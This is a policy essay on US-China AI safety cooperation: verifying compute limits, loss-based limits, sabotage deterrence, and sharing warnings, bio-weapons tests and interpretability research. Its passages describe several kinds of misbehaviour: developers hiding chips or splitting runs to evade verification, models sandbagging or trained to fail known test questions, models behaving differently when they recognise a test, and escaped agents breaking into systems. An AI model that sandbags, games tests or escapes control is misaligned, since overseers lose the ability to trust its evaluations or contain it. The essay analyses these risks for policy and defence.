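All these checks confirm that a declared run happened as described. They can't show that there was no other run somewhere else.

### Checking one training run

Suppose the two countries agree that no model may take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. (The limit is only an illustration.) A company's total is

compute = chips × speed × utilisation × time

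Speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the company achieves in practice. The company declares a run on 20,000 of Nvidia's H200s, at 40% utilisation, for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H200 performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the total is

20,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁵

This is about two-thirds of the limit. Inspectors can count the chips, look up their speed and check the dates, but they have to rely on the company to report utilisation. At 60%, which would take unusually good engineering, the company would have broken the limit. It would also have broken the limit at 40% if it had trained with 8-bit numbers, because the chip handles those about twice as fast. Inspectors who trusted only the chip count and the dates would have to assume 100% utilisation and stop the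 run after 58 days. A power meter or a sealed computer could therefore let an honest company use more of its allowance.

Hidden chips can defeat all this verification. Another 10,000 H200s in an undeclared building would add 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations in the same 100 days, taking the company's total just over the limit. That building would be close to the smallest that satellites can reliably find. It would hold less than 1% of the chips that Epoch AI attributes to China. By the middle estimate, the chips smuggled into China in 2024 would fill 14 such buildings.

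The hidden building could also reach the limit alone in just under ten months. The table shows how long undeclared sites of different sizes would take at 40% utilisation.

| H200s | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 8 years | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 10 months | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 29 days | 3 days |

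More efficient training weakens a fixed limit even if nobody cheats. If efficiency tripled every year, a run of 10²⁶ operations two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁶ today. That second figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about 9.4 × 10²⁶, which is the highest in Epoch's database according to Our World in Data.

Some developers are already well below that figure. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). LessWrong user backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. Even so, a limit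 of 10²⁶ would not have restricted most of the year's Claude models.

Lowering the limit is the obvious response, but it would require inspectors to look for smaller sites. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company now recommends 10²⁵ FLOPs as the threshold for American regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At that threshold, inspectors would have to worry about sites with only 1,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds drop, and that the eight proposals they compared focus more on monitoring known sites.

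A company can also split a run between sites. Suppose four data centres each perform 3 × 10²⁵ operations on the same model. Each site's records would show a total below the limit, but together they would have exceeded it by a fifth. The sites don't need a very fast connection. If each trained its own copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 and they exchanged compressed parameters once an hour, three gigabits per second would be enough. Splitting a run this way usually wastes some compute, and a recorder on each site's outside connection would detect such large, regular transfers. The recorders wouldn't help if one of the sites was secret.

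The agreement would therefore have to count compute per model, wherever the developer used it, and include the compute used for earlier versions. Otherwise a company could stop just below the limit, rename the model and continue training.

Small secret sites can also weaken the limit without training a large model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a cheater could develop better training methods in secret, then use them for a large training run in a declared data centre. Inspectors could check declared runs for unfamiliar methods, but they would then see a company's most valuable secrets. A Chinese inspector who did this at OpenAI would learn more than from almost any other form of cooperation. Washington should prefer a limit that allows a little evasion to one that requires such inspections.

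### What should a limit measure?

Compute is a popular choice for a limit because inspectors can count chips. But it is a poor measure of danger because the same compute can produce models of different ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of training a model to reason at length, which probably improves it more per operation than other training does.

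On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing models by how well they predict text they have not seen. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability *p* to the word fragment that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over all *n* fragments, and perplexity is another way of writing the same quantity:

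loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better models score lower on both.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each one until they understand and can monitor their models well enough. They would also check each other's safety claims. Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be (Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman publicly called for safeguards before each step up in intelligence (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Pachocki's proposal is addressed to companies, but two governments could use the same measurements.

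Its main advantage over counting compute is that it reflects improvements in training methods. If a company learned to train the same model with half the compute, the compute total would halve while the loss stayed the same. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes an employee of the AI evaluator METR who considers it much better than compute for this reason.

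Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, when developers teach the model to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

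| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan found the same pattern in three versions of Claude Sonnet, whose scores rose from 130 to 140 while their loss barely changed.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as good, at almost no cost, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), an account on the Chinese site 凤凰网科技. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that don't behave as intended. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning exercises contributed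 to some recent incidents.

These are strong objections to using loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose that. The first may matter less for newer models. *Don't Worry About the Vase* observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onward, so loss may track recent progress better than it did for the models in Kaplan's comparison. Still, a measure that barely changed during nearly three years of rapid progress would be a weak basis for a treaty.

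Comparing countries adds another problem. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts and in different units, so even their two curves can't show which company is ahead. An American and a Chinese model would have to predict the same text, in both languages, and the developers must not know it in advance. Each government could write half of it, and a sealed computer could run the test and release only the score. That would give away very little. (Pachocki concedes that publishing OpenAI's scores already gives competitors a clearer picture of its position, and Chinese competitors can read them too.)

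The sealed computer could not detect whether the developer had handed over a weaker model than its best, or had trained the model to do badly. Under a limit, developers would be tempted to make their models look weak, the opposite of their incentive in ordinary benchmarks. Tests of a finished model's abilities have the same weakness. Disguising 20,000 chips as 10,000 is much harder than making a strong model look weak.

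Kaplan would track the finished model's capabilities together with its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give such evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These measurements would describe the danger much better than compute does, but only people the company trusts could check them, which rules out a Chinese government inspector at Anthropic or an American one at DeepSeek.

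In an agreement between rivals, compute is probably more useful for deciding which models must be tested than as a limit. Inspectors from the other country could check whether a model had used enough compute to require testing, and the developer's own government could do the testing. McCandlish also argues that rules should consider what a model can do as well as the size of its training run. Models below the compute threshold would not have to be tested, and each country would still have to trust the other to report test results honestly.

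### Is joint research a safe place to start?

Experts rank verification among the safer areas of AI safety research for rivals to share. Neither government will rely on a meter or sealed computer that the other designed alone, and Bucknall and colleagues argue that both are more likely to use one they develop together.

One proposed precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The treaty limited how much detail the sensors could record. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own. American and Chinese engineers could similarly agree in advance on how often a power meter takes a reading and what it may report.

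Such research could still teach a rival several things. Studies of how to catch hidden training also show how to hide it, and the best disguise in the power-meter experiment is now public. If American experts explained which small sites their satellites miss, Chinese companies could use that to conceal smuggled chips. Work on features inside the chip would require sharing details of its design. Research on detecting split training runs might even show a developer short of chips how to combine scattered older ones, which would directly strengthen Chinese AI.

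Most of these risks come from particular subjects, such as satellite methods and chip design, that are better left to each country. The two countries could reasonably begin with power meters, traffic recorders and methods for checking random stretches of a run. Researchers have already published much of this work and can test it on old chips with open-weight models.

The next step could be modeled on a Cold War experiment. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping progress on arms control. For AI, each country could set up a room of ordinary chips, hide a small training run among other work and invite the other's engineers to find it from outside the room. The visitors wouldn't see a frontier model or a military site. If they failed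 to find the run, both governments would learn that the method wasn't ready before either relied on it.

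## Which combination of cooperation and restraint serves both aims best?

Practising verification together makes most sense if Washington might one day want to agree a limit on AI with Beijing. American experts disagree about whether it should. Some would concentrate on America's lead over China and sign no agreement. Others would exchange safety methods now and leave limits for later, and others would rely on the threat of sabotage to stop the most dangerous projects. Chinese scholars mostly want wider cooperation and fewer restrictions.

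### Keep the lead and sign nothing

In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026), who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that announcing no agreement is better than trading a lasting American advantage for a brief diplomatic success. He wants Washington to allow no further sales of the most advanced American chips to China, reject any deal that weakens existing controls, and doubt any guardrail it can't verify or enforce. He cites an estimate that the United States has 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that no longer lacks compute.

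The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* is more supportive of talks but warns that binding agreements restrain the country that honours them and help the one that doesn't. Trump took a similar position in September, when he agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

Brundage and Werner accept that the chip controls have slowed China, but think the controls only postpone very powerful Chinese AI. A tenfold increase in compute improves a model much less than tenfold, so a country with fewer chips can stay fairly close. Americans would then face powerful Chinese models built with whatever precautions China had worked out alone. Brundage and Werner also warn that if Beijing saw American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, it might cut corners on safety or combine its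 AI companies into one national champion.

Supporters of the US lead have a good argument that the controls are worth keeping for the delay they cause, since American defenders used a lead of about five months to find thousands of software flaws. But this doesn't justify refusing to cooperate, because a warning about an escaped AI agent barely reduces the lead.

### Widen the lead, then negotiate

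Chris McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, and before that he worked on arms control with Russia. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit, argues that Beijing cares more about catching up than about terrorists using AI, so an agreement that would slow China down is not achievable for now. He also thinks Washington couldn't verify such an agreement.

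He sees three ways to change this. Washington could let China catch up and hope for the best, wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, or tighten export controls until China loses hope of catching up. He favors the third. By his estimate, closing the loopholes would extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want even modest limits on it, and would comply with an agreement because it expected the United States to catch any cheating. Until then, he would hold narrow talks on safety and keep export controls off the agenda.

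McGuire also estimates that AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead makes American models four times as capable as Chinese ones, and a 24-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. His plan depends on Beijing responding to such a gap by negotiating. But he says that fear of falling further behind already drives Chinese AI policy, and more fear could just as easily lead to more spying and less testing. Beijing would also know that a United States that far ahead had little reason to limit itself.

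McGuire answers that the alternatives are worse, since one gambles on Chinese goodwill and the other on a disaster. He notes that Washington and Moscow achieved nothing of substance in nuclear talks until the Cuban crisis, then signed the hotline agreement and a partial test ban within a year. This history supports him less than he suggests. The United States already had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union in 1962, but that lead had not produced an agreement. The two governments reached agreements because the crisis frightened them both, and the Soviet Union still spent the following years building more weapons.

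### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) also doubts that the two countries can reach binding agreements now, but he doesn't think safety has to wait for them. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would take precautions out of self-interest, whatever the other did. They would also exchange warnings about new threats and methods for detecting dangerous abilities. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely, but the example shows that he wants the safety gain to be much larger than the capability gain.

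Sheehan doesn't ask either government to trust the other. American officials needn't believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but a detailed conversation often shows whether the Chinese side has really worked on the problem. Without such contact, each government tends to assume that the other is ignoring safety to win. He also thinks Americans could learn from China, which has spent four years building a system of mandatory registration and testing without dramatically slowing its companies.

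MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, borrow Sheehan's idea of parallel action and propose a shorter agenda. It covers hacking; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and failures such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. Each delegation would include technical experts and officials senior enough to act. Export controls would stay in place on a separate track, which would also include any discussion of Chinese access to American models. Brundage and Werner also recommend competing and cooperating on two tracks.

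The Brookings agenda has a large gap on open-weight models. Experts could discuss how to make them more secure, but Washington would not press China to restrict them, even though removing the safeguards from a downloaded Chinese model is one of the easier ways for a criminal to get dangerous help. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies, and that the US government encourages open models at home. Those reasons explain why China would refuse, but they don't reduce the danger from the models.

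Parallel action also can't help where each country would prefer that only the other held back, as with a pause in training larger models. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough, but argues that the two governments can start on it immediately and adapt if the technology requires more.

### Should the talks aim at binding limits?

MacCarthy and Schonander say McGuire wants the talks to produce agreements limiting both countries' AI. They object that this would turn an exchange among experts into arms control, with each side giving something up only if the other did. But in the passage they quote from, McGuire is explaining why Beijing would probably refuse constraints on China. Their summary also leaves out his timetable. For now, he wants much the same talks as they do, confined to safety and separate from chips.

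They do disagree about what such talks can achieve. McGuire thinks talks can build relationships but won't change Beijing's priorities, so China won't make serious safety commitments until American power makes it want them. MacCarthy and Schonander think exchanging methods is useful in itself, and they don't want Washington to use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI.

MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a model, because the two governments would have kept humans in control anyway and negotiated only when and how to say so. McGuire thinks it is probably the only agreement of its kind, because he can't see either country giving up the advantages of AI in any other military field. Both views could be right, in which case governments will easily reach such agreements only where they have to give up little.

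Who has the better argument depends on the danger. Chinese regulators and developers have their own reasons to keep terrorists from using their models, so better testing methods could help even without any commitments. But advice alone won't persuade either country to stop training more capable models, and McGuire is right that only an enforceable limit would stop them.

The next US-China meeting is too early for a treaty. At a Brookings event in October 2026, someone asked James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage. "The short answer is no," he replied, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He explained that the two countries view the risks differently and that the data needed for such negotiations is lacking. Inspectors also can't yet reliably find small hidden data centres. Washington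 can work on that problem for several years without deciding whether it wants a treaty.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends a more drastic idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks had proposed it earlier that year with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI.

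They expect no superpower to let a rival build an AI that would allow it to dominate everyone else. A threatened government would first try covert measures, such as corrupting a training run, and could go as far as physically attacking data centres. The clearest trigger would be AI systems doing AI research entirely on their own, because that could turn a lead of months into an unbeatable one. The governments would discuss such triggers in advance and work out how to verify each other's activities. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation, this threat relies on sabotaging the rival's project before it is finished.

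This proposal assumes less goodwill and a more extreme danger than any of the others. It also implies that the long lead McGuire hopes for could provoke an attack instead of a negotiation.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI deterrence would lack features that make nuclear deterrence work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that anyone would believe the threat. Michael Mazarr, who works at RAND, says neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious moment at which to attack. Two governments watching each other nervously for an unclear signal could start a war by mistake. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the approach requires a level of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence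 Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI smarter than humans.)

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these dangers, and that spies and hackers will target rival AI projects whether or not anyone has a doctrine for it. They argue that clear warnings and mild first steps would make a sudden attack less likely, and that under most projections self-directed AI research would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. This answers the complaint that their plan creates a new danger, but it doesn't show that a government could find a well-hidden project or stop it.

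The plan would also set the United States back somewhat on both aims. Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments not to protect their AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as a drastic escalation. But a laboratory that Chinese saboteurs can get into is also easier to steal from, so this advice conflicts with better security for model weights, one of the few measures that serve both aims with little trade-off.

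Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. He wants the two governments to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and he wants the United States to watch China's progress closely and make its own infrastructure and data centres hard to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry. Mazarr expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, with no single breakthrough giving one country control. If he is wrong, a frightened government might break its promise not to attack. Resilience would be useful either way, and it does not help Chinese developers.

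### Chinese proposals for wider cooperation

Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare testing methods, incident reporting and rules for releasing models. The two countries would also make their labels for AI-generated content compatible and work together against fraud and deepfakes. For emergencies, Xiao suggests that they first name contact points in the relevant agencies. These contacts could later grow into a fuller crisis system.

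Xiao asks Washington to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue but doesn't make removing existing ones a condition. The Fudan University researchers, who treat chips as a test of sincerity, go further and expect long-term cooperation to grow from a shared understanding of what neither side will accept.

These proposals assume that China wants safer AI for its own sake and that the American lead is too small to be worth the mistrust it causes. Some Americans are sympathetic, including Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations. Mallaby, whom The Wire China interviewed, has argued that the chip controls have failed and that the two countries need a safety agreement like those of the Cold War.

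The main objection to trading chips for cooperation is that Washington couldn't take the chips back if Beijing stopped cooperating. The Chinese reply is that Washington can't expect frank talks with people it is trying to hold back. That is reasonable, but Beijing agreed to the incident channel while most of the controls were in force. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that experts disagree on whether safety talks require tighter or looser controls. So far the talks seem to have required neither. Washington can therefore consider Xiao's technical suggestions without offering chips in return.

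### Which assumptions fit the evidence?

Much of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about China, the US lead in AI and the danger from AI. Some of the assumptions in the table are explicit, and others follow from the papers' recommendations.

| Package | China's intentions | The American lead | Urgency of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the lead, sign nothing (Harding) | Will exploit concessions | Large, but the compute advantage could fade in two to three years | A stronger China is the main danger |
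| Widen the lead, then negotiate (McGuire) | Wants to catch up, and will accept limits only when it can't | Eight months, and could reach 24 | Serious, but a binding deal can wait |
| Safety in parallel (Sheehan) | Will reduce some risks for its own reasons | Real but not guaranteed | High, because nobody knows how to keep more powerful AI safe |
| Narrow exchange, with controls separate (MacCarthy and Schonander) | Shares a few practical worries | Matters little for the talks | High enough to start now on a short list |
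| Deterrence by sabotage (Hendrycks and Khoja) | Will act to stop American dominance | Months, but could suddenly become decisive | Extreme once AI does its own research |
| Wider cooperation (Xiao) | Wants safety and fair treatment | Small and shrinking | High, because accidents could escalate |

China's domestic record fits Sheehan's assumption best. Chinese institutions have done steadily more about criminal misuse and less about loss of control, as one would expect from a government that acts on the risks it believes in. The lead of four to eight months is long enough to be useful but too short to justify waiting for China to give up. The greatest uncertainty is about urgency. If AI systems were about to take over AI research, exchanging testing methods would look very inadequate, and both governments would have to seriously consider limits.

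On present evidence, the best combination is to keep the chip controls, hold a narrow exchange on safety, protect American models and infrastructure better, and keep developing verification methods in case limits become necessary. McGuire and his critics at Brookings could both accept most of this. Officials would still have to decide case by case what the exchange should include, such as whether to hand over a particular test.

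### Five questions for any proposal

American officials could put every proposed step through the same five questions.

1. Does it reduce a risk that both countries share?
2. What would China learn from it?
3. Could China learn that anyway, and how soon?
4. Can the United States stop or reverse the step?
5. Does it still work if the other side cheats?

US officials can reject any step that doesn't reduce a shared risk. What China would learn from a step matters only to the extent that China wouldn't soon have found it out by itself. Being unable to reverse a step is a serious problem if the step gives away something valuable, but hardly matters otherwise. Chinese officials will ask the same questions about what Americans would learn, so any proposal has to satisfy both sides.

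Here are the answers for three proposals in their simplest form, before any redesign.

| Question | Warning that an agent has escaped | Shared test for help with biological weapons | Joint interpretability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces a shared risk? | Yes, immediately | Yes, possibly a lot | Perhaps, after some years |
| What would China learn? | Which computers to protect | The questions, the prompting methods and which steps American scientists find hard | How models work inside, including ways to run them more cheaply |
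| Could it learn that anyway? | Often, but later | The prompting methods, probably; the questions, perhaps not | Published findings, yes; private ones, more slowly |
| Reversible? | Washington can stop sending warnings | No | Washington can end the project but can't take back the findings |
| Works if China cheats? | Mostly | Poorly | Poorly |
| Decision | Go ahead | Redesign | Redesign, with low priority |

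### Warnings about escaped agents

The United States could warn China about a runaway AI agent while teaching Chinese AI developers almost nothing, because a short warning need only describe the victim's computers. American warnings would make China less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, even if Beijing never sent any in return. Beijing could falsely blame a runaway agent for a spying operation, but it could do that without a warning channel too.

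In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a larger effort, partly modelled on the maritime safety talks that the two countries' militaries began in the 1990s. The two governments would use a standing body to agree on definitions, routinely exchange information, set procedures for warnings and review incidents. These tasks differ in how much they would reveal to China. Agreeing on definitions would reveal nothing, and the governments need them. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning. Reviewing an incident, however, could reveal how an agent planned its break-in.

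Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested avoiding this problem by starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides exchange limited information about worrying incidents, including incidents that are already public. For example, officials and engineers could go through the Medicare breach using only published facts. Each side would learn whether the other would have sent a warning, when and to whom, without having to reveal any secrets.

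Warnings about military systems need to be even shorter. A Lawfare article describes a scenario in which an autonomous American drone loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea. Washington would want to tell Chinese forces that nobody had ordered the drone's behaviour, but a full explanation of the fault would show them how to make other drones fail. Washington could instead give only the drone's position and say that its behaviour is unintended.

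Lawfare also describes a case in which China learns that an AI built in a third country is amassing money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The channel, as Bessent has described it, is for warnings about each side's own models, so the two governments would have to widen it. This would probably be worthwhile, because neither would have to admit a failure of its own. But a government's warning might reveal how it had been watching the foreign laboratory, so the warning should describe the danger and leave out the source.

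### A shared test for biological weapons

A complete test would include the questions, the correct answers and the methods for getting the best performance out of a model. Sharing all this with Chinese developers could ruin the test as well as strengthen their capabilities. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to refuse or fail exactly those, then report that the model is safe, although it would still answer similar questions from a terrorist. A careless developer could produce the same false result by accident if the questions got into its training data.

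The two governments could instead agree on what the test should measure, such as how much a model helps a novice beyond what is already on the internet, and on the threshold for alarm. Each would write its own questions and keep them secret. They would tell each other only whether a model had reached that threshold.

One country's test might be much easier to pass than the other's. To find out, both governments could run their tests on the same few older open-weight models, with the safeguards removed, and compare the ratings. If a model passed the Chinese test but failed the American one, the Americans would know that the standards differed without seeing any of the Chinese questions. The comparison should also show the difference between Chinese tests for forbidden content and American tests of how much a model actually helps an attacker.

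The relative-gains formula, *U* = *R* − *kS*, can show the benefit of the redesign using hypothetical numbers. Suppose that sharing the whole test reduces risk by *R* = 4 and gives China a spillover of *S* = 3. Washington gains only if *k*, its concern about China's relative gains, is below 4/3, or about 1.3. If sharing only results reduces risk by 3 but cuts the spillover to 0.5, Washington gains as long as *k* is below 6. The redesigned test is slightly less useful, but Washington could accept it even with much greater concern about China's relative gains.

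A Chinese developer could still report a false result. If it releases the model's weights, American testers can check the claim within weeks. By then the model can't be recalled, but the check would help the US decide whether to believe the developer's next report. Chinese testers couldn't check most American models in the same way, because the weights are private and the public versions have safeguards. Beijing might reasonably ask for something to make up for this, and Washington should prepare a response.

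Withholding the questions would lose some of the safety benefit, because an inexperienced team would write weaker ones than the Americans could have supplied. Sheehan suggests discussing general approaches if technical details are too risky. General advice on designing a test would help such a team without giving it the questions. The United States could meanwhile develop the detailed questions with allies. Camp and Bachman name Britain and Japan as partners to turn to if cooperation with China proves impossible.

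### Joint interpretability research

Both countries worry that AI models may behave differently once they recognise a test. At the Brookings event, Sheehan suggested exchanges on how to test such models. If a model can do this, its good results on a biological test mean little. Joint research on how models work inside could one day help, because it might show whether a model's test results are misleading.

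But that benefit is uncertain and probably distant, while discoveries that help developers short of chips build more efficient models could come sooner. If the project used a frontier American model, Chinese researchers would also need access to the model's internal workings. They could contribute little and still take home what they learned, and the US government could respond only by ending the project.

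Researchers could instead use older open-weight models to study methods for detecting concealed behaviour, and publish their findings. Each country would then apply the methods to its own frontier models in private. Americans would see the findings as soon as the Chinese did, and nobody would gain access to a secret model. However, the results might not apply to newer models. Publication also helps criminals if the findings show how to remove safeguards, as the work on refusals did, so the researchers would need to agree beforehand on what to withhold.

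This redesign achieves less than the one for the biological test. There, testers can tell a government that a model is dangerous without revealing the questions. In interpretability, a single discovery may make a model both easier to check and cheaper to run, and no agreement can share one effect without the other. Scientists in both countries can already do the safer version without a government project, provided their governments let them meet.
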